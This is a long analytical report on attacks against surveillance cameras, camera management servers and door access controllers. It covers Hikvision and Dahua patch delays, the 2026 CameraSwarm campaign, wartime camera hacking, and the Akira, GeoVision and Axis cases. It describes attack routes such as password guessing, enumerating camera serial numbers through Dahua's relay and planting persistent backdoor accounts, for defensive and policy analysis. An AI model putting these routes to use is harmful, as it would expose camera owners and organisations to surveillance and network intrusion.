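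In 2025, UK organisations faced more than 67 million attempts to exploit one long-standing Hikvision flaw, according to teiss' *67 million cyberattacks target Hikvision cameras in UK, exposing legacy security risks*. The figure counts attempts detected at the edge of organisations' networks, not compromised cameras. A firewall can log an attempt even when there is no Hikvision camera behind it, and one program can make thousands of attempts a day.

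Other manufacturers' products show the same pattern. On a single day in December 2024, CISA (2024) listed four camera and recorder flaws as exploited. Two were in NUUO recorders, with catalogue numbers from 2018 and 2022, and two were in Reolink cameras, with numbers from 2019 and 2021.

Attackers may target cameras even without a flaw to exploit. *Scans for Hikvision Intelligent Security API* (Ullrich, 2026) describes a new kind of scan, noticed in July 2026, aimed at the interface that lets other software manage Hikvision cameras. The interface is publicly documented and requires a password. Ullrich thinks the scans were probably meant to identify the cameras, and perhaps to prepare for password guessing.

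### The vendors' delay and the owners' delay

Hikvision and Dahua each took about three months to publish a fix, close to the 90 days that bashis gave Dahua before disclosure. An exposed camera still unpatched in July 2022 had gone at least 285 days with a fix available, three times as long as Hikvision took to publish one. By that measure, owners were responsible for much more of the delay than vendors.

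Writing the fixes seems to have taken little of the vendors' three months. Bruneau notes that Hikvision told owners to update any firmware dated before 28 June 2021, a date only eight days after the discovery. The first safe versions for Dahua's cameras have build dates between 30 June and 7 July, according to GCVE's entry, or 11 to 18 days after the company received the technical details. A build date does not show when testing ended or when owners could download the firmware. Still, the dates suggest that most of the wait was for testing, preparing versions for many models and telling the public. If AI tools write fixes faster, owners of cameras like these might receive them only a week or two earlier.

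The second Dahua flaw was even easier to avoid. According to bashis, it affected only firmware older than about the first half of 2020, so an owner who had updated within the year before the report was already safe from it.

But vendors caused some of the delay that looks like owners' neglect. On the day Dahua announced its fix, bashis could not find the new firmware for several of the test devices. Dahua pointed to a different website, asked which models they were, and then said it would upload the files in batches. Hikvision revised its list of affected versions several times, most recently on 31 December 2021, according to Rapid7. An owner who checked the list in September and did not find their camera's version might have needed to check again 103 days later.

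The fix also had to pass through other companies. In a letter, Hikvision asked its partners to work with their customers to install the update, which works only if the installer is still in business and can still contact the customer. Dahua makes devices that other brands sell under their own names, and bashis warned that these had the flaws too. The owner of such a camera may never have heard of Dahua and so would have no reason to read its advisory.

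In an interview with Zorz, published in August 2026, Rob Janssens of Hikvision Europe argued that manufacturers should make cameras more secure by default, for example by requiring a new password and keeping unneeded services switched off. He expects a camera to last ten years and doubts that an installer will remember a security manual after five. He also said that automated scanning can now very quickly find a risky setup that might once have gone unnoticed for months.

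Janssens has an interest in presenting his company as responsible, since Hikvision is under US sanctions and faces scrutiny in Europe. But Zukas's figures support him on passwords: Hikvision's cameras are rarely open, while budget recorders often are. His argument is harder to apply to the 2021 flaws, which let an attacker skip the login, so a forced password doesn't help and the camera needs new firmware. Janssens counts firmware maintenance among the basics, but says such controls work properly only if the customer keeps control of the device and maintains it. That leaves the job to owners, many of whom, he accepts in the same interview, have lost their passwords and paperwork.

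He also conceded that no responsible manufacturer can claim its software has no vulnerabilities. On 22 July 2026, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-57600* (2026), which describes a flaw that lets an outsider retrieve some sensitive data from certain Hikvision cameras without logging in. Even owners who have installed every update since 2021 may have to update again.

### Cameras that never get a fix

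Some cameras have no update to install. Top10VPN describes another critical Hikvision flaw, disclosed in September 2022, that let attackers access cameras remotely and steal administrators' login details. It affected more than 400,000 cameras, five times as many as CYFIRMA had counted as unpatched two months earlier. Hikvision offered no fix for many of the older cameras affected.

This will keep happening if cameras last ten years, as Janssens estimates, because the IoT Security Foundation's figure of three to five years of updates would leave them unsupported for at least half that time. Cheaper flaw-finding would do longer-lasting damage to these cameras than to supported ones, whose vendors can still issue fixes.

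For the Dahua flaws, CISA tells agencies to apply the vendor's remedy, or to stop using the product if there is none. Zukas gives home users a cheaper option, which is to treat a recorder that has had no firmware update in years as untrustworthy and take it off the internet. The recorder can still store video, but its owner can no longer watch from a phone by connecting to it directly, which is often why someone exposed it.

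## The 2026 takeover of 14,000 Dahua cameras, and cameras in wartime

In the summer of 2026 one attacker broke into more than 14,500 Dahua cameras, mostly by guessing passwords. The threat-intelligence company Hunt.io reconstructed the campaign in *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026) from the attacker's own files. The files record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they show how low an attacker's success rate can be when each attempt costs almost nothing.

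### How the files came to light

On 23 July 2026, a Hunt.io crawler that looks for folders left open on the web copied 2,616 files from a rented server. The operator had started a simple web server in the machine's main folder, which exposed the attack programs, target lists, results and a history of typed commands. Hunt.io notified the national response teams on 10 August and published its report on 18 August.

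The campaign lasted 35 days. The operator set up the server on 17 June, began guessing passwords the next day, and first tried Dahua's vendor relay on 25 June. On 12 July, the operator began an attack using two old software flaws. The largest wave came on 22 July, the day before the crawler arrived.

These records are better evidence than most counts from scans and honeypots because they list devices on which an attack apparently worked. Their accuracy still depends on whether the operator's programs correctly identified successful attacks.

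### Three ways in

| Route | Yield | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 12,324 addresses | An exposed device with a guessable password |
| Two flaws from 2021 | 1,923 cameras | Firmware without the fix |
| Vendor relay | 283 cameras | Cloud access switched on |

The total of 14,530 is the sum of these three numbers. Hunt.io describes the 14,530 as unique devices, but the sum might include a camera twice if the operator reached it by two routes. The password-guessing program saved 13,229 records for its 12,324 addresses, so some addresses may have had several devices behind them.

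The headlines overstate how many of the cameras were in the war zone. SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* places all of them in the two countries, as does the title of Hunt.io's own report. But the largest single batch, taken on 18 June, came mainly from consumer internet providers in Mexico and Vietnam, and the operator concentrated on Russia and its neighbours only later. The location is clearer for the 1,923 cameras taken through software flaws, about 1,660 of which are in folders labelled as Ukrainian.

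Guessed passwords account for 85% of the total, even though Dahua makes owners set a password on a new device. That requirement doesn't prevent weak or reused passwords. One unusual password opened eleven devices at eleven different addresses, and two others opened ten each. Hunt.io suspects that an installer had set the same password for many customers. It was already on the operator's list, so it didn't protect those customers, however strong it looked.

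The two flaws, which let an attacker skip the login, take less than a second to exploit on an unpatched camera. The operator's program then created an extra account on each of the 1,923 cameras. This account survives a change of the owner's password and, on most firmware, a factory reset, so an owner who installs the update also has to find and delete the account. The program also copied other passwords stored on the cameras, including those used to connect to a recorder, so the owner has to change these too.

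### What a hit rate of 0.38% is worth

Hunt.io recovered logs from 24 password-guessing runs. Nine of them broke into nothing at all. On one evening the operator tried the same list of about 55,000 addresses three times, with these results:

| Run | Hit rate | Cameras | Addresses tried per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.044% | about 24 | about 2,300 |
| 3 | 0.38% | about 209 | about 260 |

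The evening's runs gained access to between 209 and 233 cameras, depending on how many of the earlier 24 appeared again in the last run. Owners are unlikely to have weakened their passwords between runs, so the improvement probably came from changes to the program or its settings. Russian comments in the code describe fixes for earlier faults, such as thousands of connections that the server had silently dropped.

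At one minute per address, working through the list by hand would take 917 hours, or about 23 working weeks. Each camera would take more than four hours of work at the best of the three rates and 38 hours at the middle rate, which is too long for anyone to bother.

A program can try hundreds or thousands of addresses at once. Hunt.io gives no price for the server, but if it cost $100 for the five weeks, taking over each of the 14,530 devices cost about 0.7 cents. At half the hit rate, it would have cost 1.4 cents. An attacker can make up for a low hit rate by trying more addresses, which internet scans supply.

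This also limits how much better passwords can reduce the overall problem. If half the owners with guessable passwords had chosen good ones, the operator would still have broken into about 6,000 devices by guessing passwords. But a password that nobody else uses would have protected an individual owner against the guessing.

A lockout, which blocks further guesses after several wrong ones, is similarly limited. It protects a camera whose password is not among the first few guesses, but it costs the attacker very little time, because the operator's program stopped guessing after five failures and moved on to the next device. The attacker can also come back later and try a software flaw instead.

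### Reaching a camera behind a firewall

The relay route accounted for the fewest cameras, but it undermines the advice to take old equipment off the internet. A firewall usually blocks connections from outside but allows connections from inside, so a camera with cloud access switched on can contact the manufacturer's relay. The owner's phone app also contacts the relay and supplies the camera's serial number, and the relay connects the app to the camera. Such a camera is not an exposed device, and an internet scan cannot find it.

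According to Hunt.io, Dahua's relay accepts connections from anyone with the credentials built into every copy of Dahua's app, which other researchers had already recovered. With those credentials, someone needed only a camera's serial number to reach it. Serial numbers are predictable because cameras in the same model family share most of the number, and the rest counts upward almost in sequence. One of the operator's programs covered about 7.3 million candidate numbers across seven model families.

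Dahua told Hunt.io that reaching a camera is different from controlling it, since the attacker still needs a valid login or a software flaw. Hunt.io accepts the distinction but says most of the cameras required neither. Its evidence is a comment in the operator's code, according to which 89.4% of the serial numbers in use gave an open connection without authentication.

That percentage is the operator's, and an open connection through the relay may still lead to a login. The relay's yield of 283 cameras fits Dahua's account better. An earlier scan in the operator's files had found 2,246 live cameras in one model family. If nine in ten of those had needed no password, the relay should have yielded about 2,000. But one copy of the relay program was still running when the crawler copied it, so the operator may have run out of time. The operator may also have reached some of the 283 cameras without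 ever controlling them. Leaving out all 283 would lower the total only to 14,247.

The operator also had a program that worked out account recovery codes from serial numbers. Anyone with such a code could reset a camera's administrator login through Dahua's cloud without knowing the password, so an owner who only changes the password remains at risk. Dahua says that updating the firmware prevents attackers from generating new codes, and that codes already issued eventually expire.

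### The warnings of October 2026

In late October, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described attacks through the same cloud service. *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that intruders had changed the settings of cameras and recorders and created accounts on them. CERT-UA did not say how many devices the intruders had taken over, when, or who was responsible. It is unclear whether these attacks were part of CameraSwarm. The article includes no response from Dahua.

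The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine* (2026) adds that attackers could test guessed serial numbers in bulk with no limit or lockout. After finding a camera, they still used a weak or known password, or the flaws from 2021, to get in. This supports Dahua's distinction between reaching a camera and controlling it, but owners who relied on a firewall to protect cameras with old passwords or old firmware were still exposed.

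Dahua had known for a year about research into its relay, which a security team called ITRES had published in October 2025. The CameraSwarm operator used some of ITRES's code. According to Dahua's *Security Advisory* (2025), dated 15 October, the company investigated the issues ITRES had reported and developed patches for them.

According to Hunt.io, Dahua's advisory covers a narrower flaw, which an attacker can use only after logging in. ITRES separately documented the guessing of serial numbers, which has no entry in the public catalogue of flaws. The 2025 patches do not seem to have closed this route, since CERT-UA was still warning about it a year later.

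CERT-UA and Hunt.io advise owners to update the firmware and to switch off cloud access unless they need it. Blocking the relay's internet addresses is less reliable, because Dahua spreads the service over many addresses. Owners who need to view their cameras remotely have safer options, which depend on how the building's network is designed.

### Borrowed tools, and no sign of AI

The operator wrote little of the toolkit from scratch. Hunt.io traced its components to at least six other developers, including researchers who had published work on Dahua's protocols and flaws. Three copies of the program that guesses serial numbers show how the operator adapted it. The oldest has Spanish comments, the next mixes Spanish with Russian, and the last is entirely in Russian.

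The operator could evidently program, but was careless. One script included a warning to run it only on a rented server, but the operator tested related code on a personal laptop, which left a username in the log. The operator also made the worse mistake of publishing the whole working folder.

Hunt.io reports no evidence that the operator used AI. It mentions AI only when describing an unrelated campaign that spread the same Windows malware found on this server. The operator could still have used a language model, since these models are good at translating and tidying other people's code, and their use may leave no trace. But working tools for all three routes already existed, so the operator did not need a model to find a flaw or write an exploit. An AI agent might have shortened the three and a half weeks between the first password guesses and the first use of the 2021 flaws.

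### What the attackers did with the cameras

The CameraSwarm files show that the operator's password-guessing program took a still picture from each camera it entered, discarded dark and featureless ones, and posted the rest to a Telegram channel with the login details. A companion program skipped parts of the internet where the local time was outside 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Hunt.io thinks the operator probably wanted usable daytime pictures, but says the timing could equally have been meant to hide the traffic among normal business activity.

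Hunt.io concludes with moderate confidence that the operator planned to pass access on to someone else. Anyone who holds a recovery code can use it, and the toolkit saved logins in a format that Dahua's camera management software can import. Hunt.io acknowledges that the import files would be equally useful to an operator who wanted to watch thousands of cameras alone. SecurityWeek notes that the motive remains unknown. Nothing in the files shows a military use, and the operator broke into cameras on both sides of the war.

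A much smaller case shows more about how an intruder used the cameras. *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* (2026) describes another open folder, which Hunt.io found in late May 2026. The operator had built a web application for finding cameras, breaking into them and watching them in a browser. It listed 58 compromised cameras, all at Ukrainian internet addresses, with the flaw or login used to break into each one. A log recorded how long live viewing sessions lasted and how many frames the operator received.

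The operator had clearly chosen areas to search, because scanning scripts and target lists were named after Dobropillia, Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, cities near the front line. The cameras seem to have been ordinary. A handful were labelled with the Russian word for a small café, and the one saved picture appears to show a warehouse or industrial space, though Hunt.io could not verify it.

The same server held a script that monitored visitors to a different application and sorted them into roles that matched types of drone operator, such as pilots of fixed-wing drones and of drones flown by a live video feed. Hunt.io never recovered this second application and does not know what it showed its users, so the script does not establish that drone crews were watching the hacked cameras. Hunt.io also says that the data tie neither application to any military activity, and it does not link the operator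 to a state.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, has described a case with a more definite military purpose. According to Antoniuk, the SBU said in January 2024 that Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras on apartment buildings in Kyiv, changed their direction and streamed the video to YouTube to observe air defences and critical infrastructure. The SBU is a party to the war and this is its own claim, but the claim is specific about the cameras, the changes and the purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that the agency had secured about 40,000 cameras since the 2022 invasion. Ukrainian government institutions and military units were still buying Dahua equipment in 2026.

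Attempts to hack Hikvision cameras in Ukraine also rose sharply in September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Хтось масово зламує вебкамери в Україні* (2026), which cites GreyNoise. GreyNoise saw only scans and attempted break-ins through an old critical flaw, although the headline translates as "Someone is hacking webcams en masse in Ukraine".

### Iran and the timing of camera attacks

Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim about military use of cameras. The security company saw attacks on Hikvision and Dahua cameras intensify on 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war in the Middle East. The targeted cameras were in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, where there was also missile activity linked to Iran. On 1 March the attackers also targeted cameras in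 specific areas of Lebanon.

Check Point observed scans and attempts to exploit known flaws. It inferred that Iran uses hacked cameras to support missile operations, mainly for battle damage assessment (checking what a missile hit). The timing and the choice of countries fit that explanation. They would also fit a general surge in hacking against Iran's enemies, although the attackers' focus on two camera brands suggests they specifically wanted video.

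The attribution to Iran is based on Check Point's tracking of a set of rented servers and commercial VPN connections. Many customers can share a VPN connection, so an outsider cannot easily check who was behind a particular attempt.

In June 2025, an Iranian ballistic missile hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, shortly after Iran reportedly took control of a street camera facing the building. This case comes closest to linking a camera with a strike, but even if the report is right, it does not show whether anyone used the video, either to aim the missile or to judge the damage. Shykevich (2026), in *IP Cameras in Modern Warfare*, reports that attempts on Hikvision cameras in Israel rose by 1,200% during that month's war, to thirteen times the earlier level. The slides give no starting number, and the figure again counts attempts, not successful takeovers.

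Check Point suggests that defenders could treat a wave of camera attacks as an early warning of missile strikes. That would be hard, because the company also saw waves against Israel and Qatar on 14 and 15 January, more than six weeks before the war began. Iran had closed its airspace at the time, apparently expecting an American strike. To test the idea, someone would have to count the waves that no strike followed as well as those that preceded one.

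The attackers needed only known flaws, and patches existed for all five that Check Point saw them try to use. Shykevich lists three flaws from 2017 among the seven most exploited in cameras, and describes the attacks as straightforward, with public code available. In the same slides, Hikvision accounted for 42% of the exploited cameras and Dahua for 10%. Much of the rest was TP-Link equipment and cheap wireless cameras, so buying a different brand would not by itself have protected an owner's cameras.

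## Camera software as a way into company networks

The camera takeovers of 2026 mostly gave attackers video, logins and machines for botnets. Attackers can also use a camera system to reach an organisation's other computers, because guards usually view and configure the cameras from a Windows PC on the company network. In autumn 2026 the security company Huntress traced two sets of break-ins to the camera management software on such PCs.

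### Break-ins through an unidentified program

The first set of incidents took place in September and October. Zorz (2026), in *Compromised camera management software gives attackers a way into corporate networks*, reports that Huntress traced several incidents to a program called CMS.exe but could not confidently identify its maker. The file had no version information. Its text included a web address linked to a Korean company that sells cameras and recorders. A brand that may be connected to that company offers a downloadable package containing the same text. Huntress stressed that this was only a possible source.

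The analysts also could not find out how the attackers had taken over the program, because it had left no logs. After the takeover, CMS.exe launched a second program, which Huntress identified as a tool for controlling the PC remotely. The attackers then hid malicious files behind a genuine Microsoft program and set that program to start at every login.

The South Korean security company AhnLab found more of the same infections in Korea. IntelFusions' *Korean DVR software used to plant a data-stealing backdoor* (2026) summarises AhnLab's analysis. The malware records keystrokes, takes screenshots, steals passwords and card numbers saved in the browser, and searches for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. AhnLab says the same attackers have also used it outside Korea.

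The malware can also forward connections, which would let an attacker reach other machines on the network through the PC. Neither Zorz nor IntelFusions describes the attackers doing this, so the evidence shows thorough control of individual PCs but not how far into each company the attackers went. Zorz does not say how many victims there were beyond "several incidents".

It is unclear whether a fix exists. AhnLab advises owners to install the vendor's latest updates and change the passwords in the camera software, but it does not know whether the attackers used a flaw, a setup mistake or a built-in feature. AhnLab says the camera software itself installs the program that Huntress took for a remote-control tool. That would fit the misuse of a built-in feature, which an update might not prevent, but a flaw in the installation process could leave the same traces.

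### Thirteen GeoVision customers

The cause of the second set of break-ins is clearer. *Unpatched GeoVision camera software gave cryptojackers a side door into 13 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) describes attacks on customers of GeoVision, a Taiwanese maker of surveillance and access control products. Most took place between 8 and 10 November. Every intrusion started from a service in GeoVision's software, and a search of the victims' internet addresses found exposed GeoVision devices and management interfaces.

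Once inside, the attackers ran scripts that checked for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. They downloaded a driver that other attackers had used to tamper with antivirus software, and changed settings, probably to stop three Windows security processes from starting. Huntress' *GeoVision Camera Software Abused to Deploy XMRig Cryptominer* says only that they "tried to disable Defender", so it is unclear how well this worked. They then installed a program that uses the victim's processor and electricity to earn cryptocurrency.

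Huntress reviewed a sample of the affected machines and told Markovic that they ran a version of the software built on 24 April 2024. In April 2026 GeoVision had published an advisory on three flaws that let an outsider run code on that version without logging in. Huntress thinks the attackers most likely used one of the three, but has not determined which. If so, the owners had at least 192 days' warning before the main wave of attacks. GeoVision had released a fixed version, but Huntress could not confirm whether GeoVision still supported these installations.

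The attacker had six months to turn a published advisory into working code, so they did not need an AI agent to do it faster. Cheap AI labour might matter more after a break-in. Mining cryptocurrency earns only a little from each company PC, but it works on every machine and the attacker doesn't have to know what the company does. An agent that could explore each network and judge what was worth stealing would make the same thirteen break-ins more valuable.

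The attackers had also prepared to keep their access. Their software could find new control servers through BitTorrent's file-sharing network, so taking down the current servers would not have cut the attackers off from the infected machines. A Huntress analyst described it to Markovic as "botnet-like". Lasting access would suit someone who planned to sell it later, but a miner also earns more the longer it runs.

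### How Akira used a webcam

The ransomware group Akira broke into a company through an internet-facing remote access system before it turned to a camera, according to *Camera off* (2025) by S-RM, the consultancy that responded to the incident. The group installed a commercial remote-control program to keep its access, copied out data, and moved to one of the company's Windows servers.

There the attackers tried to install ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner has to pay to recover them. The company had endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that runs on each computer, monitors programs and can block them. The EDR immediately quarantined the compressed file that held the ransomware, before the attackers could unpack it.

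The attackers had earlier scanned the internal network and found several webcams and a fingerprint scanner. They chose a webcam with several critical flaws, including one that allowed remote control. The webcam ran a small version of Linux, and Akira already had a Linux version of its ransomware. They ran that version on the camera and encrypted files across the company's network.

The camera had no security software installed, and S-RM doubts that any would have fit in its limited storage. The ransomware ran on the camera and reached the server's files through ordinary file sharing, so there was presumably no malicious program on the server for the EDR to find. The attackers would have needed permission to change those files, but they may well have had it by then because they had already logged in to a server.

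The camera was sending an unusual amount of file-sharing traffic to a server, which S-RM says might have alerted the security team if anyone had been monitoring the device. Network segmentation would have been a stronger defence than monitoring, because a camera that can connect only to its recorder can't encrypt files on a server.

The webcam's effect on the outcome is harder to judge. The attackers had already stolen data and could have demanded money to keep it private. If the webcam had been up to date, they might have tried the fingerprint scanner. Steve Ross, a director at S-RM, told IT Brew (2025) that the attackers were "pretty driven" and would find whatever weakness there was. S-RM does not name the camera's model, so outsiders cannot check whether its maker had fixed the flaws.

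S-RM found EDR in use to some extent in 40% of the incidents it handled in 2024. This shows that attackers often get around it, whether because it is missing from some computers, nobody reads its alerts or, as in this case, they use a device that cannot run it. The 40% is not a failure rate, since a company whose EDR stops an attack early has less reason to call in a consultancy.

Nothing in S-RM's account suggests that Akira used AI. But the attacker had to notice the failure, go back to the scan results, recognise a usable device and switch to different ransomware. Those steps once required a skilled person, but AI agents respond to failure in much the same way. If they can do this reliably, many more intruders could use neglected cameras as a fallback.

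### The Axis management servers

Attackers may find software that controls many cameras more attractive than any single camera. In 2025 Claroty examined such software from Axis Communications, a Swedish manufacturer. ASIS International reports that organisations using Axis equipment might have dozens or hundreds of cameras, and that Claroty's researcher Noam Moshe wanted to know whether those cameras offered a way into an organisation's network.

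Moshe's team studied Axis Device Manager, a server that configures a whole collection of cameras, and Axis Camera Station, which lets staff view the video. Claroty's *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* describes four flaws and an attack that combines flaws to run code on both products without logging in. An attacker could therefore take over the server and the guards' PCs.

The need to combine flaws is easy to miss. Claroty's entry on the most serious flaw, *CVE-2025-30023*, rates it 9.0 out of 10 for severity but describes an attack by an "authenticated user", someone who has already logged in. An owner who read only that entry might conclude that a strong password was enough. CISA's *Axis Communications Camera Station Pro, Camera Station, and Device Manager (Update B)* (2025) gives a fuller warning because it covers the flaws together and lists bypassing the login as a possible effect.

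Claroty's researchers found more than 6,500 servers exposing the vulnerable service in internet scans, according to BeyondMachines. Nearly all of these servers were probably vulnerable at first, because GCVE's *CVE-2025-30023* lists every version before the repaired ones as affected. For most products, many exposed devices already have the fix. Moshe told The Hacker News (2025) that attackers could use the same kind of scan to list vulnerable servers and choose their targets.

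Keeping the server off the internet removes that risk but leaves another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Uncover Critical Flaws in Axis CCTV Software* explains that an attacker positioned between a viewing PC and the server could decrypt the traffic between them and run code. An intruder who got into the company network another way, as Akira did, might be able to reach that position.

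Axis fixed the flaws reasonably quickly. Claroty found them over a few months in early 2025, and Axis had released fixed versions of all three affected programs, including both editions of Camera Station, by the time Claroty presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August. Discovery, reporting and repair therefore took at most about seven months, and the time from report to fix must have been shorter. Hikvision and Dahua each took about three months to fix their 2021 flaws.

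CISA published its advisory on 18 December 2025, about four months after the conference, and updated it in January 2026. A facilities manager who relied on CISA's advisories would have left the server vulnerable for those four months, even though the existence of the flaws was already public.

Axis said it knew of no exploitation or public attack code, according to Claroty's entry, and declined to give further details of the flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because a vendor learns of an attack only if a customer notices and reports it, and the CMS.exe case shows how little evidence this kind of software can leave. If Huntress is right about GeoVision, attackers have since exploited the same class of flaw in a competitor's product.

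Claroty also told Facilities Dive that bans on Chinese technology have left fewer vendors to choose from, which makes it more important to protect the remaining platforms. Claroty sells that kind of protection, but the Axis flaws support its point. An organisation that replaced its Hikvision cameras with Axis ones in 2024 would have had a serious flaw in its new management server.

### One camera compared with the server

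A flaw in a camera gives an attacker one view and one small computer, while a flaw in the server can give control of every camera it manages, along with a PC that is much more useful for attacking the rest of the company. Claroty says each exposed Axis server could manage hundreds or thousands of cameras, though that is what the software allows and typical installations may be smaller. Even at 50 cameras each, the 6,500 servers would control 325,000 cameras, and an attacker would need only about 290 servers to match the 14,530 devices of the CameraSwarm campaign.

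The GeoVision attackers seem to have had little interest in the cameras. They used the PC's processor, which is far more powerful than a camera's. A company therefore can't reliably judge its risk by the value of what its cameras film, because even a camera that overlooks an empty car park may be connected to a PC that holds staff passwords.

One advantage for defenders is that the server can run ordinary security software. Huntress could reconstruct much of the activity on the Windows machines even though the camera program had kept no logs, whereas the webcam Akira used had nothing to record the attack. Huntress's count of thirteen victims is a minimum, because a company that does not monitor its camera server may never learn that someone else is using it.

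Patching a server is also less work than patching its cameras. In a building with 300 cameras, one update to the management software fixes a flaw in the server, but a flaw in the cameras may require 300 firmware updates, and some models may no longer receive them. Updating the server does not update the cameras, so all 300 can still be vulnerable afterward.

Camera management software is probably easier to search for flaws, because a researcher can install it on an ordinary PC and some vendors offer it as a free download. An AI agent can work on it without special equipment. Moshe's team took a few months to find four flaws in the Axis products. If agents can do similar work in days, vendors will have more flaws to fix, and owners who were still running a 2024 version in November 2026 will fall further behind on updates.

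Huntress advises companies to list their camera management software, restrict who can connect to it, and watch for unusual programs and outgoing connections. Restricting access is the most urgent step for companies whose servers can be reached from the public internet, because it doesn't require a vendor update and works even when the flaw is unknown, as with CMS.exe. It costs little if guards watch the video from inside the building, but more if they work from another site and need a protected connection.

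## Door access systems: exposed panels and slow repairs

An exposed access control system may let a stranger decide who gets into a building, whereas an exposed camera shows them what happens inside. Modat's *Doors Wide Open* (2025) counted more than 49,000 exposed devices for access management and physical security in early 2025. Modat looked mainly for products that companies use and left out devices in residential buildings, so apartment blocks' entry panels would add to the total.

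### What the 49,000 devices gave away

Modat describes the devices as misconfigured, but it counted how many were exposed. It reports seeing hundreds of thousands of employee records. If every device had revealed the records of 100 people, the total would have been almost five million. In its subtitle, Modat calls "thousands of organisations" physically vulnerable, which fits a much smaller group of systems that showed their contents to anyone. Many of the others may have responded with a login page.

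The worst systems let strangers change records as well as read them. On one, Modat's researchers could see and change employees' names, birthdays, hire dates and phone numbers, and replace their photographs. An intruder could use such a system to add an entry for themselves. Other devices controlled vehicle gates by number plate, and anyone who reached them could add a car to the permitted list or block one. Modat also found fingerprint and face data, which employees can't change as they would a stolen password.

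Italy had 16,678 of the devices, a third of the total, followed by Mexico with 5,940 and Vietnam with 5,035. The United States had 1,966 and the Netherlands 147. Italy has far fewer offices than the United States, so the gap probably reflects one popular product or the habits of a few installers.

Modat says it contacted owners directly but does not report how many then took their systems offline. TechRadar's *Thousands of misconfigured building access systems have been leaked online* adds that vendors were working on a fix. A vendor can make a product require a password, but the owner or installer has to move the system behind a firewall.

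Owners can also be hard to find. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), from Censys, another scanning company, found that about 70% of some 134,000 exposed industrial control systems were on consumer and mobile networks. Addresses on these networks are often registered to the phone company, so researchers who found a door panel connected this way would also struggle to warn its owner.

Newer counts cover narrower groups of products, so they can't be compared with older counts to identify a trend. Censys' *New on the Map* (2026) cites more than 16,000 exposed systems that use KNX, a building-control standard that can also operate doors.

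### The Linear eMerge E3: attacks before a full repair

The Linear eMerge E3 is a door controller for shops, banks, clinics and other businesses. In April 2019 the researcher Gjoko Krstic presented flaws in building management and access control systems from several manufacturers. He had found more than 100 in a year, ten of them in the E3, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Linear eMerge Access Controllers Exploited in the Wild*. One of the E3 flaws, CVE-2019-7256, lets an outsider take full control of the controller without logging in.

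Krstic said Nortek, the E3's maker, was the only manufacturer that refused to communicate with his company, Applied Risk. Nortek said it had already dealt with the flaws. Applied Risk replied that it had never had a chance to give Nortek the details, so it is unclear what Nortek had repaired.

The first known attacks came on 9 January 2020, according to Hackread's *Hackers exploiting vulnerability in smart doors to launch DDoS attacks*. By early February the security company SonicWall was seeing tens of thousands of attempts a day. The attackers installed malware that used the panels to flood websites with traffic. None of the press reports describe anyone using the flaw to open a door.

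Two reports overstated SonicWall's findings. SonicWall had found about 2,300 exposed panels that were potentially affected, but Paganini (2020), in *Attackers are hacking NSC Linear eMerge E3 building access systems*, reported that hackers had already compromised more than 2,300. Hackread wrote that attackers were targeting tens of thousands of devices a day, although SonicWall had counted attempts rather than devices.

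Even if that had been true, 2,300 panels would have been a small gain compared with Mirai's 600,000 devices. But Krstic had already done the expert work, and the attackers could add one more flaw to an automatic scanner with little effort. Even an uncommon model can attract attackers once someone has published a way to break into it.

It is hard to say when E3 owners could fix the problem. The table shows several possible dates and the number of days from the first known attacks to each.

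| Date | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | Vendor announces firmware with improved security | 154 |
| 27 June 2023 | Vendor issues a bulletin on the E3 | 1,265 |
| 5 March 2024 | CISA publishes an advisory on the 2019 flaws, with the vendor's advice to upgrade | 1,517 |
| 25 March 2024 | CISA adds CVE-2019-7256 to the KEV catalogue | 1,537 |
| 24 April 2025 | CISA publishes an advisory on another serious flaw | 1,932 |

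The first date comes from *Significantly Upgraded Linear® e3 Firmware Delivers Enhanced Security* (2020), published by Nice, the Italian company that now owns the Linear brand. The 2020 firmware may have contained a repair, but at least one early repair was incomplete. The security company Intruder reproduces the US government's record of CVE-2022-31499, a later flaw that gives an outsider the same kind of control and exists because the fix for CVE-2019-7256 did not fully work. The record is inconsistent about which versions are affected. According to its description, the problem ends with version 0.32-08f, but its list of affected versions continues to 0.32-09c.

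The vendor's letters to customers suggest it was still looking for a lasting solution in 2023. In May, Linear (2023) said attackers had compromised some of its telephone entry products, which let visitors call someone inside from the door or gate. It advised owners to take them off public internet addresses until it had a permanent solution. On 31 October, Nice (2023) was still working on "permanent enhancements" to its access control panels and recommended a firewall. These letters are weaker evidence about the E3 itself, because they concern telephone entry products and access panels in general.

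The safest date for a full remedy is therefore 5 March 2024, when CISA published *Nice Linear eMerge E3-Series* (2024), more than four years after the first attacks and nearly five years after Krstic's talk. *Nice Linear eMerge E3-Series* lists twelve flaws from 2019 in version 1.00-06 and earlier, and repeats the vendor's advice to install the latest firmware. Even if the June 2020 firmware counts as the remedy, owners waited 14 months after the talk, compared with about three months for the Hikvision and Dahua camera flaws of 2021.

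A faster repair was possible. AUSCERT's *Nortek Linear eMerge 50P/5000P* (2020), from an Australian computer emergency response team, reproduces a CISA advisory of 2 July 2020 on flaws in two other Nortek panels. That advisory listed a patch or upgrade as the remedy, 44 months before CISA's advisory on the E3.

Owners caused most of the delay in repairing the cameras, but the vendor caused much more of the delay in repairing the E3. A landlord who installed every E3 update on the day it came out could still have had a vulnerable panel for years. Taking the panel off the internet would have stopped these attacks, whatever firmware it was running.

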